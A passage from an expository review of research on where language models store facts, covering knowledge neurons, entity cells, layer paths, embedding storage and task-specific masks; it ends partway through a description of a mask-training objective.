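Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tested this claim on BERT, an older model that fills in a blank in a sentence instead of continuing a text. Their version had 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored every neuron by its contribution to the probability of the correct word. Let $\bar w_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$ on the prompt, and $P(w)$ the probability of the correct word when the experimenter sets that neuron to $w$. The score, an application of a method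 called integrated gradients, is

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = \bar w_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

The experimenter turns the neuron up from zero to its normal activation and adds up the changes in probability along the way. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. But because the formula varies only one neuron, the integral also has an exact value:

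$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = P(\bar w_i) - P(0)$$

If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.52 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.08. A high score means ablating this one neuron makes the answer less likely, so an ablation test on high-scoring neurons is not independent evidence.

A neuron can score highly because of a prompt's grammar or wording. To remove such neurons, Dai and colleagues used about nine different prompts per fact. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the top score. They then kept only those that recurred in most of the prompts, starting with a threshold of 70%. They adjusted this threshold for each relation until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The resulting average of 4.13 therefore reflects the procedure at least as much as BERT.

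The small overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts shared 1.23 neurons on average if they had the same relation and 0.09 if they had different ones. The neurons responded to the relation as well as the names. The neurons for the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland had an average activation of 6.36 on a sentence that called Dublin the capital and −0.30 on one about enjoying the city.

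Setting the activations of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect. These changes are relative, so the model keeps most of its ability to recall the fact when its knowledge neurons are set to zero. For example, a probability of 0.50 for "Paris" would fall to about 0.35, and "Paris" could well remain the top answer.

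Dai and colleagues also edited facts through these neurons. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from each neuron's output vector and added eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they edited random neurons the same way. This is weak evidence of storage, because any neuron active at the blank will pass on a word added to its output, whether or not it carried the old answer. Dai and colleagues called their studies preliminary, and other researchers have since disputed that such neurons hold facts.

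### Entity cells

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* uses prompts about different facts concerning the same subject, whereas Dai and colleagues used different wordings of the same fact. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a single brain cell that stands for one person. The term comes from a mocking 1969 lecture by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025).

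The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model, and 200 well-known people, places and works. The researchers filled templates such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they converted each activation into a number $z$, its distance from the neuron's mean on 399 generic prompts, in standard deviations. They then ranked the neurons by

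$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

with both quantities taken over the prompts about one entity. A neuron with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 36, while a neuron with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4 scores only 16. The top neuron becomes the candidate entity cell. The template list covers 100 attributes, but the stated setting is two prompts per entity, so the standard deviation in the denominator is a rough estimate.

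For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5, although the search covered all 28 layers. The top neuron for Paris was neuron 231 in layer 1, which also ranked first for "Paris" written in other scripts. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" shared a top neuron, and so did "FBI" and the agency's full name. These neurons therefore respond to something more general than a particular string of letters.

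In the ablation test, the researchers multiplied the neuron's activation by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3, whereas an ordinary ablation would set the activation to zero. At −3, the neuron writes three times its usual output with the sign reversed. They scored recall so that 1 meant no loss and 0 meant the level for an unfamiliar name. At −3, recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind, with a substantial loss for the target and no general breakdown of the model. The paper treats this as evidence of necessity, but reversing a neuron is a stronger intervention than removing it. A model that can recall facts about Obama without the neuron might still fail when the neuron's output is reversed.

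*The injection test.* The researchers took a question such as "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?" and replaced the name with "X". At that token they set the hidden state to an average over entities, so that the model would treat X as some entity but none in particular. They then set the cell's activation to

$$m + \alpha\,(v - m)$$

where $m$ is its value in the average state and $v$ its value when the prompt names the entity. The measure, pass@5, counts a success if the first token of a correct answer is among the model's top five predictions.

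Given the real name, the model correctly answered 109 of 262 questions about the 131 entities, and the researchers ran the injection on those 109. The correct neuron recovered the answer in 63.3% of them, compared with 1.8% for the average state alone and 1.8% for a neuron that belonged to another entity. One neuron was usually enough when the method worked, since 41 of 79 entities passed with a single neuron and 42 passed with several.

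That is a large effect for one neuron, and the wrong-cell control rules out the explanation that any strong disturbance at X would produce the same result. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers tried values of $\alpha$ up to 200, where 1 gives the cell its normal activation, and kept the best one for each entity. They describe this choice as possibly optimistic. Some of the successes may need activations that the model never produces by itself.

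The result also depends heavily on the model. In the table, an entity passes the injection test if injection restores at least 30% of the probability the answer has when the prompt names the entity, and does clearly better than both controls.

| Model | Entities that pass ablation (of 200) | Of these, entities that pass injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
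| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo-7B, ablation also harmed recall for the control entity. Further training does not seem to change the cells much, since the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B has the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, about a third of the entities have no cell that passes the ablation test, and the method works better for more popular entities.

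### Address or content

Suppose that a neuron in layer 1 adds a vector $u$ to the residual stream whenever the prompt names the Eiffel Tower, and that a matrix $M$ in layer 15 turns $u$ into a vector that favors "Paris". If an experimenter removes the neuron, $M$ no longer receives $u$ and the model loses the answer. It can still name the Louvre's city, because the Louvre has its own vector. If the experimenter injects $u$ at a placeholder, the model answers "Paris" again. The neuron is necessary, sufficient and specific to the tower, yet it holds no information about a city, since changing $M$ would make the same $u$ produce "Rome".

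In this example, the neuron is an address for content stored in $M$. Removing the neuron can make that content impossible to retrieve, and restoring the neuron makes it available again, even though the neuron never stored it.

Several results for entity cells fit this reading. In Qwen2.5-7B, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a cell, and both pass the ablation test. Troy and Helen of Troy also share one. A neuron can only scale one output vector, so what distinguishes facts about the city from facts about the club must come mostly from elsewhere. The cells also come before the middle layers. In a different model, GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found that restoring an early state stopped helping once they froze the MLP outputs above it. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* itself describes the cells as access points to factual circuits distributed over the network.

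However, the results do not rule out that the Obama cell's output contains facts about him. Injection would also succeed if the output vector, which has thousands of components, included a little of "Michelle" and a little of "Hawaii", and later attention heads selected whichever the question required.

A transplant could test whether the Eiffel Tower's neuron stores the tower's city or only helps retrieve it from other weights. An experimenter could train two copies of one model further on texts that are identical except that one set puts the tower in Paris and the other in Rome, then copy the neuron's input and output vectors from the Rome model into the Paris model. The answer should change to "Rome" if the neuron stores the city. Otherwise it should stay "Paris", and transplanting the weights that do store the city should change it. Further training may put a fact somewhere other than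 where the original training would have, so a stricter version would train both models from scratch, which is practical only for small models.

Freezing is an easier but less decisive test. The experimenter repeats the injection but holds the later MLP outputs at the placeholder to their values from a run without the injection. If the model still outputs Michelle's name, the cell's output carries the name in a form that attention can use directly. If it doesn't, the later layers either supply the name or decode it from the cell's output, and the test does not distinguish between these possibilities.

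Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish "value neurons", which raise the answer's probability directly, from "query neurons", which help activate the value neurons. They found the value neurons in deep layers and the MLP query neurons in shallow and middle ones, with attention in between. Zeroing ten MLP value neurons in Llama-7B cut the average probability of the correct answer from 21.5% to 9.2%. But intervening on about 1,000 query neurons also had a large effect, so a drop after ablation does not show which kind of neuron was ablated.

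Value neurons seem the better candidates for content, but a neuron can contribute the answer without holding the fact. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The connection between the Gospel and John therefore lies in whatever activates the neuron on that prompt.

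Dai and colleagues measured their neurons at the blank and found most of them in BERT's top layers, where such neurons would be expected. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied their scoring method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small and found largely the same neurons for different facts; eight appeared in at least 16 of 20 prompts. Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points. Balogh concludes that these neurons route information that arrives through attention, and that the score doesn't distinguish influence from storage. The experiment covers only one layer of a small model and omits the filter across paraphrases. In BERT, moreover, facts with different relations shared almost no neurons. Still, the experiment shows that a high score alone can't establish storage.

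### Sparser and easier to describe

Superposition led many researchers to abandon single neurons for sparse autoencoders. These are separately trained networks that re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Several studies from 2026 suggest that researchers gave up on single neurons too early.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with autoencoder features on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They looked for the smallest set of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that preserves the model's preference when every other neuron is held at its average. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect performance, matching the autoencoder features. Part of the improvement came from replacing integrated gradients, the method behind knowledge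 neurons, with a score that needs only one backward pass.

They also traced how the model answers a factual question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Turning down a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. That neuron has a clear role and strongly affects the answer, but its role concerns the general relation between states and their capitals. It affects Austin and every other state capital alike, so it cannot be where the model stores any one of them.

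In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert layers on each forward pass raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of individual neurons. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron's strong activations from the description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it. In a companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata makes a preliminary estimate that roughly 90% of neurons in another model, Qwen3-32B, have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. An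 automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

These findings weaken the objection that neurons mix unrelated things too thoroughly to be useful units. They also make entity cells less surprising. But even an accurate description of when a neuron fires doesn't show whether the neuron stores a fact or serves as an address for retrieving it. A neuron that fires only on mentions of the Eiffel Tower could do either.

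A small share of neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts include the neurons for everything that predicting a token requires, including grammar, so they don't estimate how many neurons serve one fact. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of the neurons involved represent concepts related to that fact.

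## The case for spread and redundant storage

Shone and Dunlap report that a model gets a fact wrong only after many of its neurons have changed. The fact may be spread, with several parts of the network each supplying a piece of what recall needs, or it may be redundant, with several parts each able to supply the answer alone. Researchers have found signs of both, but most of the evidence comes from experiments on activations, which bear more directly on how a model computes an answer than on which weights store the fact.

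### Recall in stages

The newer work builds on an account in which recall happens in stages. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how information flows through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts per model that the model completed correctly. Their method, attention knockout, blocks attention from one token position to another. For example, on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the experimenter would set the attention from "in" to "Eiffel Tower" to zero in a window of neighboring layers and measure how far the probability of "Paris" falls.

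Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject.

As the model processes a subject's name, its state at the name's last token comes to contain much more than the name. Geva and colleagues converted this state into a ranking of vocabulary words and counted how many of the top 50, excluding common words, occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers and approached 50%. For Iron Man, a late layer of GPT-2 XL gave words such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share was much lower for the embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token before the first layer. Even the best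 token of each name averaged only 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J. Early MLP layers added most of the information about the subject. Attention heads in the upper layers then extracted the requested attribute, a pattern that Geva and colleagues saw in about 70% of predictions.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, describe an additional first step, in which attention in the first layers gathers the pieces of a name at its last token. They credit this finding to Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

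Meng and colleagues hypothesized that attention only copies what the middle MLP layers have supplied. Geva and colleagues found that the attention heads that extract attributes often encode mappings from subjects to attributes in their own weights. If such a mapping is specific to the Eiffel Tower, part of the fact that the tower is in Paris is stored in the attention weights. But a head could also extract the city from the enriched state of any landmark, without needing to store any one landmark's city.

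### Contributions that add up

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that fact extraction in Pythia-2.8b has several independent parts. They tested prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" using direct logit attribution, which passes one component's output through the unembedding matrix to measure how much it adds to each word's logit. They also extended the method to divide an attention head's contribution among the tokens that the head reads.

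Some attention heads draw more than ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. These subject heads raise the scores of words associated with the subject whatever the question is, so on a prompt about Michael Jordan's country, one of them still raises the score of "basketball". On the same prompt, relation heads, which have the opposite ratio, raise the scores of countries in general. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers also raise the scores of many answers of the right type.

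A model can rank the right answer first even if no single component does. Suppose a subject head adds 2 to the logits of "France", "Paris" and "iron", and a relation head adds 2 to those of "France", "China" and "Sudan". Each head alone leaves a three-way tie, but together they add 4 to "France" and at most 2 to any other word.

The answer in this example depends on both heads, but only the subject head contributes information about the tower. Chughtai and colleagues patched the strongest relation heads to test whether they depend on the subject, and the model's performance did not fall on average. If the training text had put the tower in China, the relation head could have been the same. Several heads can therefore contribute to an answer without each storing a copy of the fact. The two roles may overlap more in larger models, where preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend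 more on the subject.

Shone and Dunlap describe recall as running through several paths. In their fact traces, they distinguish the number of neurons behind a fact from the clarity of each neuron's role. They examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output, and they tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

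Shone and Dunlap still call these facts readable, because the neurons on the paths mostly represent concepts related to the fact. For the Eiffel Tower, a readable set might include neurons that add "France", "Paris" or "capital". In an unreadable set, each neuron's output would look arbitrary, and only their combined output would favor "Paris". But a neuron can have a readable role without being where the fact is stored, as with the "say a capital" neuron.

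### Attribute-computation paths

Hochman and colleagues asked how many layers must process a subject's name before the model can answer. They define an attribute-computation path as a set of layers that, applied in order to the subject's representation, lets the model give the correct answer. A path is minimal if dropping any layer from it makes the model fail. A minimal path is not always the shortest, because a different, smaller set of layers may also lead to the correct answer.

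Their main example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". For contrast they use the same prompt with Bill Gates, where the answer is "English". The method has three parts:

1. *Lock.* The experimenter copies the state of Merkel's name after one layer into all the layers above it, which cancels any further processing of the name. Layer 9 is the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German", so the search for a path need not go beyond it.
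2. *Isolate.* This operation tests a candidate set of layers. The first layer in the set receives the original embeddings of Merkel's name, and each later one receives the output of the layer before it in the set. Every skipped layer receives the state from the Bill Gates run.
3. *Greedy search.* Starting from the embeddings, the experimenter skips as many layers as possible without losing the answer. A jump to layer 5 fails, because the model answers "English". A jump to layer 4 works, so layer 4 joins the path, and from its output the next jump reaches layer 8. The search stops at the layer found by locking, or sooner if locking the current state already produces "German".

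The Gates states matter because attention can carry information from the name to the words after it at any layer. At a skipped layer, that information comes from a Gates state, so that layer cannot be the source of "German".

To look for a second route, Hochman and colleagues reran the search without the upper limit. Because the search always takes the longest jump, it then moves into deeper layers. They ran both searches on 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). Path lengths in the table count the embeddings as one step.

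| | Llama, main path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, main path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Average skip, in layers | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Average final layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |

For most facts, no single layer does all the processing of the subject's name. The claim that paths skip layers holds better for Qwen, where 78.6% of main paths skip at least one, than for Llama, where 33.1% do. The typical Llama path is the first few layers in order. The search found an alternative path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. In about a third of prompts, joining the start of the main path to the end of the alternative also produced the right answer.

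All of these tests treat a whole layer, attention and MLP together, as one unit, so they can't show which of the two is responsible for the effect. Choe and colleagues found that the answer differs between model families.

Hochman and colleagues ran two further tests on the state at the end of the main path. When they overwrote it and the states above it with those of the other subject, the model lost the answer in more than 99% of cases. But when they supplied only that final state and left the other subject's states in the earlier layers, Llama still failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.05%. So in about half the cases, the answer also depends on information that passes from the name to the rest of the prompt at an earlier layer.

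Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses the deeper layers in the alternative paths during an undisturbed run, or whether they are "degenerate remnants of the training process". The depth of the paths also depends on the intervention. When the experimenters filled the skipped layers with the path's own latest state instead of another subject's, path lengths barely changed, but the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93. A greedy search misses many combinations of layers, so there are probably more usable routes than it found. Spare routes would also fit the observation that when an experimenter ablates one component, others often compensate.

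### The localist's reply

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge across many layers, and they call the view that facts are stored in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". They also suggest that an edit can work by changing any necessary step, which could explain why the best layers to edit often differ from those identified by tracing.

A defender of localized storage can accept all of Hochman and colleagues' measurements and still reject their conclusion. By their own description, a layer on a path may extract part of the answer from the weights, prepare the subject's state for extraction, or convert an extracted value into a usable form. Only a layer that extracts the answer needs to store any of it. Suppose only layer 6 stores the Eiffel Tower's city. Layers 1 and 3 combine "Eiffel" and "Tower" into a key that layer 6 responds to, and layer 8 converts layer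 6's output into a form attention heads can use. Recall fails if any of these four layers is missing, so the minimal path has four layers even though only one stores the fact.

The alternative paths are harder to explain this way. Overlap with the main paths might explain some of them, since a path counts as an alternative if it differs from the main path at all, and both could pass through layer 6. But the alternative paths mostly use different, deeper layers, so overlap is unlikely to explain every case.

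The isolate operation controls only the states at the subject's tokens, and every layer still runs at the other tokens. Both paths might carry only the information that the prompt is about Merkel, and one set of weights elsewhere could then supply "German". Those weights could be in an attention head that reads the name, or in deep value neurons like those that Yu and Ananiadou found. The lock operation has the same limitation. If the answer survives locking at layer 9, the rest of the network can get "German" from that state, but the state itself might not contain it. About 15% of paths need correct information to leave the subject's tokens as early as layer 0. Hochman and colleagues did not expect this, because the attribute should not exist yet at that layer, but it makes sense if the information leaving is the subject's identity.

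Another of their results is weak evidence against this reply. They inserted states from along the paths into an unrelated prompt to see whether the model would write the subject's full name. It did so for only 12.9% of main paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen, so the paths usually don't produce an identity that this method can detect. But a state could still single out Merkel for later layers without making the model write her name.

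The experiments give good evidence that several layers must process a subject's name, and that different sets of layers can do so when an experimenter forces them to. They do not show whether those layers' weights store the answer once, several times or in pieces. Answering that question requires changing the stored facts and seeing which weights must also change.

### Facts in the embeddings

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on small models in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. In the standard theory, which *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) develops, embeddings are random labels, and the attention or MLP weights store the link from each label to its facts. With $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, the number of these weights must grow roughly in proportion to $NR$. Ravfogel and colleagues asked what happens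 if training can also shape the embeddings.

They proved that a one-layer transformer can then recall every fact with embeddings of length $6R \log N + 1$ and an MLP whose width grows only as $R \log N$. In their construction, a subject's embedding contains one block for each relation, and each block encodes the answer. The Eiffel Tower's embedding would have a block for its city and another for its builder. The MLP only selects the block that the question asks for. One simple way to do this uses a signal $r$ for each block, which is 1 if the prompt asks for that relation and 0 otherwise. If every entry $b$ of a block is 0 or 1, then

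$$\mathrm{ReLU}(b + r - 1) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } r = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } r = 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the city block is $(1, 0, 1)$, the code for Paris, and the builder block is $(0, 1, 1)$. The question "where is it?" passes the city block through and sets the builder block to zeros. To change the tower's stored city to Rome, an editor would rewrite the city block and leave the MLP unchanged. The construction does not compress the facts, since each of the $N$ subjects needs its own embedding and the total parameter count is about the same as before.

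To test whether training finds such a solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models on randomly assigned answers for 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. Trainable embeddings of length 128 were enough to memorize everything, but when the embeddings were frozen at random values, 16 relations required a length of at least 512. A simple linear map for each relation could recover the answer from the subject's trained embedding almost perfectly. It did no better than chance on frozen embeddings, so the facts had to be in the other weights. The same architecture can therefore store the same facts in different places, depending on which parameters training is allowed to change.

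In the most direct test, Ravfogel and colleagues replaced the facts after training. They drew a new random set of answers, calculated embeddings that would encode them, and kept the MLP frozen. The model reached substantial accuracy on the new facts with no further training. This tests storage in the strong sense far better than an ablation could. Removing the MLP would destroy recall, even though the MLP cannot be where the model keeps the facts, since it also works for facts that were not in its training data.

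Models that are too small to store all their facts also make errors consistent with this account. With 16 relations and embeddings of length 24 to 48, between 78% and 84% of errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, as if the model had named a tower's builder when asked for its city. The rate expected by chance is 0.37%. Models with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy made this kind of error much less often.

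Storing facts in embeddings requires a larger model when a question chains several facts, as in "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", and the model must answer in one pass. For $k$ linked questions, it needs either an MLP about as wide as the full list of facts or embeddings whose size grows roughly as $R^k$. If the model can write out each intermediate answer, it looks up a new embedding at every step, and one layer is enough.

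In large language models, unlike these small ones, no single embedding belongs to the Eiffel Tower, because its name is more than one token. A state that encodes the landmark's attributes has to form in later layers. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such states in five pretrained models by training linear probes to predict the answer from the state at the last subject token. They scored each probe by the average of one divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a perfect probe scores 1. For people, the score rose from 0.44 before the first layer to 0.69 at the best layer, and for buildings the best score was 0.56. The best layers were usually between half and four fifths of the way through the network. As they acknowledge, this evidence is correlational, and it does not identify the weights that supplied the information.

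## The case that there is no single record of a fact

Some researchers doubt that a fact has a single record, meaning one set of weights that the model draws on for every question about that fact. They think a model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" from one set of weights and pick Paris from a list of options using another. If so, asking where the model stores the fact would make sense only for a particular way of asking for it. This doubt goes further than the claim that a fact is spread over several layers, or that several layers can each supply it, because in both cases every question about the tower's location could still draw on the same weights.

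The dispute is older than language models. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* discusses an argument by the philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon, who held that common sense treats each belief as a discrete state with its own causal role, an assumption they called propositional modularity. They argued that if certain neural-network models of the mind are right, no such beliefs exist.

### Grammar localizes too

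Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, examine the claim that models recall facts through MLP weights that work like a key-value memory. They call this claim the knowledge neuron thesis and count ROME as a version of it. To test the thesis, they apply Dai and colleagues' neuron search to the grammatical rule that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns and "these" and "those" with plural ones.

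In BERT, the search returned the same neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and never returned it for nouns paired with "this" or "that". Another neuron came up for 93% of the nouns paired with "this" and 75% of those paired with "that". Setting the first neuron to zero also made "two" and "several" less likely, though the search had not used those words. It also made "scattered" less likely, but that word only tends to appear with plural nouns and can go with a singular one ("scattered rioting"). The neuron therefore seems to track which words occur together, and to follow the grammatical rule only approximately.

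By the usual measures, grammar was about as localized as facts. On a scale where 1 means that every prompt gives the same pattern of neuron scores, six types of determiner agreement scored between 0.55 and 0.67, and six factual relations scored between 0.26 and 0.68. The neurons identified for grammar and for facts were both in BERT's top layers. Editing the grammar neurons changed probabilities a good deal but reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong word.

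Niu and colleagues tested whether ROME edits carry over to the reversed statement and to synonyms. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, the edits succeeded in at least 96% of cases, but only 24% to 34% passed the reversal test and 52% to 58% passed the synonym test. After one edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", meaning regularities in what words follow other words, and that these patterns do not constitute knowledge.

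That conclusion depends partly on a definition of "knowledge" that requires a model to respect synonyms and logical equivalence. A claim about storage requires less. A pattern that makes "Paris" likely after "The Eiffel Tower is in" holds the information needed to complete that sentence, and a network could store facts and grammar in the same kind of neuron. The results are stronger evidence against the idea of one record per fact, since a single record about treating toothache should also work for "tooth pain". However, the results could also arise because the two phrases produce different keys and a ROME edit changes the response to only one of them.

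### Different wordings, different neurons

Dai and colleagues kept only the neurons that recurred across most wordings of a fact. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured how much the wordings have in common before any such filter. They scored each fact by

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\text{number of neurons that appear for more than one wording}}{\text{number of neurons that appear for any wording}}$$

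If three ways of asking where the Eiffel Tower is lead to neurons {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}, the consistency score is 1/5, because only one of the five neurons appears more than once. In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of facts scored below Chen and colleagues' consistency threshold under all three scoring methods, compared with 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 42% in GPT-2. These shares depend on the threshold, but scores were low throughout. In LLaMA3-8B, the inconsistent facts averaged 0.03, and even the consistent ones averaged less than 0.2.

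Noise in the scoring could produce low overlap, so the erasure experiment is better evidence. Chen and colleagues set the weights of one wording's neurons to zero and checked whether the model also lost the answer when asked in the other wordings. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B, erasure scored 0.34 out of 1 on the original wording and 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. Erasing the neurons of all the wordings raised the score on the other wordings of inconsistent facts to 0.40. However, it also roughly doubled the model's perplexity and lowered the score for leaving unrelated questions intact from 0.90 to 0.50.

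In a separate test, suppressing or boosting a wording's own neurons affected its answer far more than doing the same to randomly chosen ones, so the search does find neurons that influence the answer. Chen and colleagues infer that for most facts the neurons belong to the query, and that attention selects which ones to use. Dai and colleagues would presumably reply that their filter is meant to remove neurons specific to one wording, because those neurons help the model read the sentence. Erasing them could stop the model from understanding that wording without changing the stored fact.

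### Facts that appear in one task before another

Asking for a fact through a different task is a bigger change than rewording the question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) compared six ways of asking for the same fact: completing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right option, choosing the wrong option, and judging a statement true or false. They first examined how models acquire facts during training.

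If all tasks read from one store, a model that can already state the tower's city in one format should be able to do so in any other format that it has mastered. Let $E(f,t)$ be the first training checkpoint at which the model reliably retrieves fact $f$ on task $t$, $E(f,\bar t)$ the first at which it retrieves $f$ on any other task, and $E(\cdot,t)$ the first at which it is competent at $t$. One store then predicts

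$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar t),\; E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

If the model correctly completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" at checkpoint 30 and learns to answer multiple-choice questions at checkpoint 40, it should choose Paris from the options by checkpoint 40.

Elhelo and colleagues followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish its intermediate versions. The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 fact-task pairs that could test it. In the 32B version it failed for 50.3% of 1,074 pairs, though a stricter standard for reliable retrieval lowered that figure to 33.5%.

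These failures do not rule out a shared store, because the definition of competence is loose. A model counts as competent at a task once it retrieves a quarter of the facts on it, so it may still miss many facts that it can state in another format. If the model learns to retrieve stored facts gradually, it will retrieve many of them late on a new task. The difference between formats is also consistent with a shared store. Facts that the model first retrieved in sentence completion were retrieved on time in the other tasks in 62% to 94% of cases, but facts first retrieved in either multiple-choice format rarely were, except on true-or-false judgments. A single weak record could be enough for the model to recognize Paris among four cities but not to produce the name unprompted.

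A statistical test on the same data has a similar limitation. Elhelo and colleagues modeled the log-probability of the right answer as the sum of a term for the fact and a term for the task, then checked whether particular fact-task combinations did better or worse than the sum predicts. They found such deviations at every checkpoint, and in the final 7B model the deviations accounted for 23% of the variance. But the sum assumes that each task is equally hard for every fact, so a single store with uneven access would also fail the test.

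### Masks for one fact in one task

The second half of Elhelo and colleagues' study looks for the weights themselves. For a fact $f^*$ and a task $t^*$, they trained a mask, which selects some of the model's MLP neurons and attention heads. Earlier studies mostly tested necessity, sufficiency and specificity separately. Here the training objective combines all three with a penalty on size:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{nec}} + \mathcal L_{\text{suff}} + \mathcal L_{\text{spec}} + \beta\, \mathcal L_{\text{spar}}$$

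The normal model gives the correct answer for fact $f$ on task $t$ with probability $p(f,t)$. This probability becomes $p_-(f,t)$ when the selected components are set to zero, and $p_+(f,t)$ when a meaningless placeholder replaces the subject's name but the selected components keep their activations from the original prompt. For example, $f$ could be the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and $t$ an open question.

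- *Necessity* is $\mathcal L_{\text{nec}} = (p_-(f^*,t^*) - \tau)^2$, where $\tau$ is the chance level. It pushes the probability of "Paris" to zero when the components are off. In multiple choice the target is 0.25, and an extra term raises the wrong options, so that the model changes its answer and doesn't just lose the ability to do the task.
- *Sufficiency* is $\mathcal L_{\text{suff}} = (p_+(f^*,t^*) - p(f^*,t^*))^2$. It rewards components whose activations alone bring "Paris" back when the prompt no longer names the tower.
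- *Specificity* penalizes side effects on other facts in the same task and on the same fact in other tasks:

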